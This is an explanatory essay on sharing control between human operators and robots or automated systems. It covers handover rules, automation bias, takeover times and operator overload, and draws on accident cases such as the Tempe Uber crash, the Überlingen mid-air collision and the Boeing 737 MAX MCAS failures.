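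Detecting the signal is also difficult. *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* describes eight people using brain signals to move a robotic arm support. A decoder that didn't rely on the individual user's data averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Electrodes inside the skull can give a clearer signal. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded newsletter, 2026) describes a study by Paul Weger and colleagues of ten people whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor epilepsy. Participants controlled a racing game with grasping movements, and an error detector reversed unwanted lane changes, though the correction ran live for only two of them.

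Even a good detector of wrong commands can add more errors than it removes if most commands are already correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 commands are wrong, and the detector undoes 80% of the wrong commands and 5% of the right ones. It fixes 40 mistakes but undoes about 48 correct commands, so the number of errors rises from 50 to about 58. If the detector briefly paused the robot instead, a false alarm would cause only a short delay, and the same detector might be worth using.

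### Rules for a transfer

A designer has to decide who may start each transfer and what completes it. The tracked robot might use these rules:

| Transfer | Who may start it | What completes it | If the other side doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes control from the software | Operator | She grips the stick and moves it | She gets control anyway |
| Software asks the operator to take control | Software | She confirms and starts steering | The robot stops and keeps asking |
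| Operator gives control to the software | Operator | The software confirms that it has a route and working sensors | She keeps control |
| Software steps in when the operator looks away | Software | Nothing further, but it may only stop the robot | The robot stays stopped until she returns |

Panagopoulos and colleagues describe other designs in which each side must consent to any transfer the other proposes, or in which the human and the software negotiate and make concessions over time. Either could work for a handover in an empty corridor, but an operator who sees the floor giving way should be able to take control without negotiating or waiting for the software's consent.

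Confirmation should show that the receiver is ready to take control. When pilots hand over, one offers the controls aloud, the other accepts them and the first acknowledges this, so both know who is flying. A button press is weaker evidence of readiness, because an operator can press it by reflex. Before a planned transfer, the robot could also require the operator to match its current steering. If the software is steering 15 degrees left around a pillar and the operator's stick is centred, an immediate transfer would straighten the robot's course towards the pillar. Fading from one command to the other could cause the same collision, because the blended command would turn the robot less sharply than the software's.

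The operator also needs to know when the robot has intervened. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), 30 people operated two robot arms, and the handles gave a tactile cue when the robot was assisting. Control returned to the operator when the assistance ended. Such a cue can reduce confusion, but it doesn't prove that the operator is ready to take over.

When nobody responds, the robot should stop safely if it can. Flip-Team leaves the robot in control and working, which is reasonable only if the robot can still do the task safely. A robotaxi in moving traffic may need to find a safer place to stop before it waits for remote staff.

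Designers can prevent repeated switching by using two thresholds instead of one. If the software requests help whenever its error exceeds 1.0 and takes control back whenever the error falls below 1.0, an error that fluctuates between 0.9 and 1.1 will cause constant transfers. If it instead requests help at 1.2 and offers to take control back only below 0.6, the same fluctuation causes none. A minimum time between transfers also helps, and *NeuroCommitSSM* filters its readiness score in both ways. The minimum time should limit only how soon the software can attempt another transfer, and must never delay a stop or the operator's override.

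The log should record every request, confirmation and transfer, with its time, the rule that triggered it, the human's and robot's commands, and what the operator's screen showed. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, think it is too complex to determine a robot's causal share in an event, because investigators would have to analyse every action that could have contributed. A good log makes that analysis easier. It also helps to keep the operator from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little control over, if the software gives her control one second before a collision.

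### Finding a bad transfer before deployment

Testers can find some faults without human participants. To test blending, they can place an obstacle between two safe courses, assign one course to the human's input and the other to the robot's, and vary α from 0 to 1. Any collision shows that the system needs a rule for choosing one course. To test switching, they can hold the error close to a threshold and count how often control transfers. They can also cut the connection at each stage of a handover and check that the robot stops and that two controllers never command the motors at once.

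Other tests need real operators. Testers should ask them to do sensible things that resemble bad driving, such as reversing or circling an object, and see whether the software takes control. Participants can call out whenever they feel they are fighting the robot, as they did in the HierEMICS study. The software should also request handovers when the operator is busy with something else, when the robot is part-way round an obstacle, and late in a shift. A transfer has failed if the operator confirms it promptly but then has a collision, so testers also need to measure how well she steers afterwards.

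The designer should then compare the complete system with permanent human control and permanent robot control on the same tasks. The threshold rule in the Flip-Team simulation would have failed this comparison. Finally, someone who wasn't present at a staged collision should read its log and work out who had control, when they received it and whether they had time to act. If the log doesn't contain the answers, the designer should change what the system records before a real collision has to be investigated.

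## When people hold the authority but cannot use it

Even a well-designed transfer can give control to someone who isn't watching, who trusts the robot too much or who has half a second left to act. That person formally outranks the robot, but the robot decides what happens. In the cost comparison, failures like these lower d, the share of bad holes that the drilling operator blocks. If the operator becomes a quarter less likely to complete each of the three steps (looking at the spot, recognising the danger and pressing the button in time), d falls from 0.6 to about 0.25.

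### Lost attention and lost skill

Engineers often automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people can't do this job well. When very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't keep them alert, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

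Operators also lose skill when they only monitor. A practised operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth actions. After months of monitoring, the same operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging, and then can't tell whether the plant or the last correction caused the problem. Operators of manual plants used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. If she has an override, more of her commands will also be bad because she has lost skill.

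Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than an experiment. A road also gives a driver more to look at than a quiet control panel. For its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, lent ten cars that could steer and control their speed to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with both functions on. They did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to their use of the automation, and they responded to requests to intervene. This is good evidence that people don't stop supervising as soon as a machine helps them, but four weeks is too short to show how much skill they would lose over years.

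One warning sign is that an operator hasn't controlled the robot by hand for months. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Training costs the most for very reliable systems, where it seems least necessary, because their operators get almost no practice from ordinary work.

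### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that suppressed its own emergency braking in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. One operator sat in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

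| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looked down |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
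| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for a second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | It gave up control when the wheel turned | Began steering left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although test drivers had encountered them.

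The one-second suppression gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert her when the second began, even though she was solely responsible for emergency braking. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely, so it didn't brake hard to soften the impact.

The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was inactive while Uber's software drove, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and partly because the brake module had no rule for which system's command should take priority if both sent one. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance,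 but the lack of a ranking between the two systems contributed to the loss of a safeguard.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. Nothing blocked the view, and the street lighting was sufficient. The operator could therefore have used her override if she had been watching. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds.

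Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its cars. The remaining operator had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Cameras recorded where operators looked, but supervisors rarely watched the video. In late 2017, the operator had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

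The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family, but in 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone, but the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

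An article on the case, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road before any alarm sounded. She wasn't simply a "moral crumple zone", because she would have had enough time to act if she had been watching. Her conviction, however, did not address the staffing and braking decisions that had made her attention the last safeguard.

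After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, added a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also let Volvo's emergency braking run alongside its own software and phased out the one-second suppression. The braking changes would help even when both operators missed a hazard.

### Watching the road and still crashing

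Eye cameras can't guarantee that a driver will act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

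They probably saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021), a further analysis of the 76 drivers, found that only those who reported high trust in the automation had crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. These results show that a check on eyes and hands can miss a driver who doesn't intend to intervene. Each driver met one obstacle after half an hour, however, so 28% isn't an estimate of how often owners of such cars would crash.

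A related problem is automation bias. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or act on its bad advice. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, though they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

A robot can have this effect without any formal authority. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it first took a wrong or roundabout route. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards a back exit, away from the door they had entered by, and all 26 followed its direction.

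Following the robot wasn't necessarily foolish, since it might have had information about a better way out. A follow-up with six people is more worrying, because the robot pointed them to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two people tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and only two left by the way they had come. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations the researchers considered. The participants, many of them students, may have sensed there was no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Only a mistake by the robot during the emergency itself kept people from following it, and some followed even then.

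For the drilling robot, automation bias lowers the operator's chance of recognising a bad spot when she looks at it. If that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, d falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A warning sign is that she approves bad proposals inserted as a test almost as readily as good ones. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of bias, because most of a good robot's proposals should be approved.

The contractor could have her mark the safe area before she sees the robot's proposal, so that she can compare it with her own judgement. This takes longer, and it fails if neither her screen nor the robot's shows the pipe. Warnings about automation bias are easier to give but less effective, as the test-track crashes suggest. In some experiments, training has made people less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing what the machine missed, though some training for student pilots has helped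 them notice such omissions.

### Too little time

Takeover time is the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act effectively. Studies often measure only the time until the driver's first action, which can make people seem ready sooner than they are. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Times varied with the driver's age, the traffic, the urgency and what else the driver was doing. A designer who plans for the average will leave too little time for many drivers.

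In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft tested takeovers in a simulator at 100 kilometres an hour. The car asked the driver to take control 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead, when it was about 194 metres away. A driver who first acted after 3.1 seconds would have about 108 metres left. Hard braking could stop the car in about 50 metres, but a driver who also had to check the next lane might need the rest of that distance.

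Each participant took over driving nine times, across three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used a similar experiment to study how situation awareness and spare mental capacity affect reaction time and the quality of driving afterwards. In both experiments, the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automated drive began. People who expect a request within a minute are probably much readier than someone who has supervised a car for two hours, so these results don't show how long a bored driver needs to take over.

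Supervising a car can delay a person's response even when they are watching. Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared ordinary driving with supervising a car that steers and controls its speed. When pedestrians and other hazards appeared, supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left to avoid a collision. Most people driving by hand responded before the hazard became urgent.

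*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers on real roads start many takeovers themselves, without a request from the car, so researchers have no alarm from which to measure the delay. It also cites research showing that takeover time alone doesn't establish safety. For example, a driver may grab the wheel in one second but still steer into the next lane.

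Operators have too little time if slow but competent people regularly act after the danger has passed or the damage is done. The designer can slow the robot or warn the operator earlier. Earlier warnings rest on weaker evidence, so more of them will be false, and people learn to ignore warnings that are often false. Slowing the robot avoids that problem but may make it too slow to be worth using.

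### Too many robots or decisions

An employer who sees an operator waiting for something to happen may give her more robots. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study human-robot interaction, proposed estimating how many she can handle from the time a robot can safely work alone, T, and the time she must spend on it, A:

number of robots = (T + A) / A

If each robot can work alone for 5 minutes and then needs the operator for 30 seconds, the formula gives 11 robots. But it assumes that the robots need her one at a time. With only five robots that need help at random times, a robot that needs her will have to wait almost a third of the time because she is helping another. She also needs time to work out what the next robot is doing.

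Many requests for human help can arrive at once when they have the same cause. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. A backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. The average number of requests on ordinary days would not have shown how many staff were needed.

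Suppose the drilling operator needs 20 seconds to check a hole properly and each robot proposes one every two minutes. She can keep up with six robots. If the contractor gives her eight and they drill unless she objects, at least a quarter of the holes go unchecked and d falls from 0.6 to at most 0.45. If the robots wait for her approval instead, no holes should go unchecked, but the queue grows unless she hurries. She can keep up by cutting each check to 15 seconds, and the log will still show that she approved every hole.

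A long queue of decisions is a warning sign, but a short one can be worse if the operator has stopped checking. Supervisors should check whether she spends less time on each decision as the workload rises, and whether she misses more of the errors inserted to test her. They can cap the number of robots, add staff or let robots stop when nobody is free. Spare staff are expensive on quiet days, so a contractor will be tempted to cut them.

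### Target approval in Ukraine

The same problem is much more serious when the decision is whether to attack. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the number of targets and the pace of fighting in Ukraine can reduce human approval to a formality. The article mixes reports of what Ukrainian forces do with inferences about how well people can supervise it.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
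| The Avengers program can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week | Reported capacity |
| Avengers doesn't fire, and people validate targets and allocate munitions | Reported practice, which Ukrainian officials describe as filtering, not replacing, human judgement |
| Octopus interceptor drones can destroy incoming drones without approval for each interception | Reported design |
| Exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" targets they can't properly assess | The writers' inference |
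| Requiring approval for every interception could cost lives in a mass attack | The writers' argument |

The figure of 12,000 isn't enough to show that approval is a formality, because the article doesn't report how many people check the assets, how long they take or how often they reject a proposal. At two minutes each, 12,000 checks would take ten people a week, working 40 hours each. At ten minutes each, the same work would take fifty people a week. Fewer than 12,000 assets may need a decision about force, since identifying an asset isn't the same as deciding to attack it.

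It is still reasonable to worry that reviewers will approve targets without checking them properly, because proposals may arrive in bursts, vehicles may move before anyone finishes checking, and tired people check less carefully. To find out whether approval works, the armed forces would have to compare reviewers' decisions with later evidence, or insert known errors during exercises and see whether reviewers catch them. Without such data, no one can tell whether the human who approves every target is an effective check or a rubber stamp.

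Octopus is different because people exercise control beforehand, by setting the rules under which the drone may fire. Nobody claims that a person approves each interception, so this isn't a case of nominal approval. According to the article, full autonomy remains rare, and most systems use autonomy for tasks such as the last stage of guidance or navigation through jamming.

### Lost communication

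A remote operator needs a working link to receive information and another to send commands. Suppose the tracked robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, its video arrives half a second late, she takes 0.7 seconds to react and her command takes another half second to arrive. The robot travels 85 centimetres before it responds, so her veto can't prevent it from hitting the surface 40 centimetres ahead, however attentive she is. To stop within that distance, it would have to move at less than about 0.24 metres a second, even if it could brake instantly.

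If the link fails completely, d is zero until it returns. In Ukraine, links fail because of deliberate attacks as well as technical faults. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost most of its antennas and communications equipment to attacks by Russia's drone unit Rubicon. An operator may still have formal authority over a drone that can no longer receive her order to abort.

A frozen video image can look like a robot standing still, so the screen should show the age of the image and when the robot last acknowledged a command. The operator's station can also send the robot a regular signal, and the robot can stop when several fail to arrive. Stopping works for a tracked robot on level ground, but a flying drone needs a different fallback, such as returning to its base. An enemy who can jam the signal can trigger any fallback. A second radio link helps only if the same jammer or power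 cut can't disable both.

### Better robots and weaker supervisors

In the earlier cost comparison, the robot's error rate e fell from 0.01 to 0.001 while d stayed at 0.6. In practice, d may fall too. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A good record also encourages employers to give each person more robots, and it leaves operators with less practice. Engineers probably fix the obvious errors first, so the remaining errors may be harder for a person to recognise.

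Meanwhile, a rarer error gives the operator fewer chances to earn back the cost of her attention and mistaken vetoes. With the drilling robot's other figures unchanged, her veto saves money only if she catches at least this share of bad holes:

| Robot's error rate, e | Share she must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.003 | 47% |
| 0.002 | 70% |
| 0.001 | More than 100% |

So she must catch a larger share of the errors, even though she may now be catching a smaller share. At e = 0.003, robot priority costs €30 per hole. Human priority costs about €26 if d is still 0.6, but about €32 if it has dropped to 0.4. In that case, a contractor who measured d on the old robot would keep a veto that now costs more than it saves.

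The decline isn't inevitable. If a robot becomes more reliable and also shows clearly when it is uncertain, its remaining errors might become easier to catch. The contractor has to measure d again after each major improvement to find out whether they have.

### Training, displays and staffing

Defenders of human priority can reply that these are failures of management, and aviation gives them some support. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, points out that airlines train pilots in how automation works and fails, and encourage them to fly by hand at times. But pilots at cruising altitude often have minutes to work out a problem, while the driver in Tempe had seconds.

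Displays can help if the operator lacks information she could use. Showing the drilling operator the pipes and cracked brickwork may improve d more than telling her to concentrate. The drivers in the test-track experiments had a different problem, because they could already see the obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* concludes that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act. Bainbridge similarly wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

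Adding a second person helps less than expected. In some experiments, teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. A second operator for the drilling robot, who relies heavily on the first, would raise d only to 0.72. At e = 0.01, the cost per hole, including pay for both operators and twice as many mistaken vetoes, would be about €56, against €54 with one operator. A second operator is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than a burst pipe, as it did in Tempe.

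Inserted errors give operators practice and show whether they are still paying attention. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The contractor can reduce that risk by telling the operator immediately that a bad proposal was a test and by preventing the robot from drilling it. At e = 0.001, the contractor would need about nine test errors for every real one to make bad proposals as common as they were at e = 0.01. The operator would have to spend time on every test.

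So the reply succeeds where the contractor is willing to pay for practice, staff and testing, unless the danger develops faster than the operator can respond. A more radical remedy is to let the person do the work while the robot watches for mistakes, as when a driver steers a car and software brakes if she misses a hazard. The person stays attentive and keeps her skill, but the employer gives up much of the labour that the robot was supposed to save.

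## When the robot should have the final say

Software that monitors a driver for mistakes can prevent a crash only if it can brake while she is still pressing the accelerator. Braking then overrides a driver who is awake and at the controls, which the human-first rule permits only as a justified exception. Aviation has decades of experience with such exceptions, and one of them contributed to 346 deaths.

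### Conditions for an exception

Suppose a human and a robot must choose between two options, one of them right, and they disagree. What matters then is who tends to be right in disagreements. If the human errs with probability h and the robot with probability r, and their mistakes are independent, the odds that the robot is right are

h(1 − r) / [r(1 − h)]

If a person with two seconds to react errs 10% of the time and the robot errs 0.1% of the time, the odds are 111 to 1 that the robot is right when they disagree. If she has a minute and errs as rarely as the robot, the odds are even. If she has only two seconds but a broken sensor raises the robot's error rate to 50%, the odds are 9 to 1 that she is right.

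An exception should therefore meet four conditions:

- A person has too little time to decide well. With more time, h falls and the robot can ask.
- The function is narrow and well tested, because engineers know r only for the situations they have tested.
- The measured risk is lower with the robot in charge, counting the harm from each side's mistakes. Odds of 111 to 1 are not enough if a wrong robot command does 200 times as much damage as a wrong human one.
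- An accountable person has decided beforehand to install the exception.

A protective stop on a factory robot can easily meet all four. When an exception lasts only two seconds, nobody can correct it as it happens, so engineers or regulators must be able to change it afterwards.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. At that height, it warns pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS didn't move the controls, so it depended on both crews obeying.

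FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the collision. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the telephones, so a German controller who noticed the danger couldn't reach him. He told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A co-pilot in the Tupolev said that TCAS indicated a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board.

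| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev passes below | Collision |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Tupolev passes above | The aircraft move apart |

The controller's order came late, but it might have worked if both crews had given it priority over TCAS. The Boeing would have stayed level, and the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it. The collision happened because the crews ranked the commands differently. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, listed contradictory rules among the systemic causes.

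A uniform rule could have put either the controller or TCAS first. The argument for putting TCAS first is that it issues an advisory only when ordinary separation has already failed, so the controller is much more likely than usual to be wrong. In January 2001, a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 followed its advisory to descend. The 747 avoided a collision with an abrupt manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people.

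ICAO (2022), the UN's aviation agency, says it had told pilots in its training objectives since 1997 to follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction. After the collision, the German investigators asked for a formal priority rule, and ICAO approved amended procedures for use from 2003. The current British rule, in CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that it is over. Under the wording that ICAO adopted, warnings about stalls, wind shear and the ground take precedence over TCAS.

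The Tupolev's crew may have had a reason to descend that the rule doesn't account for. Nineteen seconds before the collision, the controller told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* argues that this could have made them suspect a third aircraft that TCAS had not detected. That might explain why they kept descending but not why they started, because the controller's mistake came later. A pilot who doesn't follow the TCAS advisory also endangers the other crew, who rely on the two manoeuvres being coordinated.

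Pilots still sometimes disobey advisories. EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, reviewed 90 cases in 2015 in which aircraft had come too close. In two of the seven most serious, the pilots had not followed an advisory. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, wants crews to follow an advisory even if they think they can see the other aircraft, since they may be looking at the wrong one (*Follow the TCAS RA*).

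### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

A fighter pilot can fly into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn or misjudging the aircraft's height. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance. Software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. Just before it would be too late to pull up, the software takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, puts it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

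In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that it helps, but investigators have to judge whether each pilot would have recovered without it, and the count leaves out unnecessary interventions.

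The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system therefore acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the pilot can override it. An unconscious pilot, who most needs a rescue, can't use the override, so keeping it doesn't interfere with that rescue. But a disoriented pilot who is sure that the system is wrong could override a rescue they need.

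### Hard and soft limits

Some airliners also give their software priority over the pilot at certain limits. In normal operation, an Airbus with computerised controls won't exceed about 67 degrees of bank or 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick, and its software also prevents a stall. The Boeing 777 and 787 give the pilot priority. Their controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

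A hard limit lets a pilot pull back fully to avoid a mountain without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. The case for a soft limit is that an emergency may justify damaging the aircraft. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a long dive at about five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings, but they landed. Airbus's defenders can reply that its hard limits might have prevented the dive. Overall accident rates can't settle the argument, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways.

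Hard limits depend on accurate sensors. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flown by Qantas twice pitched down suddenly after its software accepted false data on the angle of the airflow, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus software therefore drops some limits when it detects unreliable data. That fits the formula, since r has risen, but h may rise at the same time. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes how ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and the crew no longer understood what was happening. All 228 people on board died. If an exception lapses when sensors fail, the designer must still give the human a way to succeed.

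### Pilots who did not use the autopilot

Nagenborg and colleagues cite American rulings on pilots who did not use the autopilot. Their source is Freitas (1985), who described the rulings in *The Legal Rights of Robots* as perhaps the first to treat a robot's judgement as superior to a human's, but the facts support a narrower conclusion.

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed while trying to land in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiffs blamed the controllers. According to Elish and Hwang, the court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and held the pilot responsible for not using it and for misusing other instruments. Freitas adds that the court said failing to use the autopilot could be evidence of carelessness, though it didn't require pilots to land on autopilot.

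Accounts of the 1981 ruling *Wells v. United States* differ. Freitas writes that the pilot switched from automatic to manual control in a crisis. Elish and Hwang write that the pilot flew into cloud without using the autopilot, entered a spiral and crashed. Unless Freitas's version is right, the case is weak evidence about overrides, because a pilot who wasn't using the autopilot couldn't have overridden it.

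In both accounts, the pilots were free to choose, and the courts judged that they had chosen badly but did not give the autopilot authority over them. American regulations still make the pilot in command the final authority and require that the pilot can disengage or overpower the autopilot. Official guidance allows three seconds between recognising a malfunction and correcting it during climb, cruise or descent, but only one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure.

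These rulings create a problem when a robot has priority. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted by Stanford CIS, observes that courts tend to blame a person who could have intervened. An operator who can override the robot only in name could therefore be blamed for its mistakes, becoming what is called a "moral crumple zone".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor measured too steep an angle to the airflow. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

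On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The MCAS software pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, which interrupted MCAS, but the software started again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times. After he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

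The pilots could have cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. A crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor was also triggering other warnings. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the motor from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column, but this didn't stop MCAS on the MAX.

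Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines to use the cut-off switches. The crew used them when MCAS responded to another faulty sensor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail with the hand wheel. The motor's power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

MCAS fails the conditions for an exception. Correcting a high nose angle didn't require software that could repeatedly overpower an alert pilot. Its function was also no longer narrow, because during development Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but congressional investigators later found that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. People at Boeing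 did decide beforehand to install the software, but they didn't tell the pilots who would have to counteract it.

The software also didn't use evidence it already had. A pilot might command the nose up once by mistake, but 20 such commands are a strong sign that something is wrong with the robot. The software could also have checked one sensor against the other. Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the nose angle becomes too steep, and never to push harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

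Boeing is known for giving pilots more control than Airbus does, but it built software that overrode them. A buyer can therefore infer little from a company's general philosophy about how a particular function will behave when a sensor fails.

### Robotaxis and their remote advisers

A driverless taxi can also have priority over the people who help it. When a Waymo car requests help from remote staff, a worker can answer or suggest a path, but Waymo says the car remains in control and can reject the advice. The passenger chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over.

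Delay is a good reason for this ranking. With the same delays as the tracked robot and its operator, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 24 metres before it responded. Despite that delay, a worker can sensibly choose a route around a fire engine, but can't be relied on to brake in time for a child.

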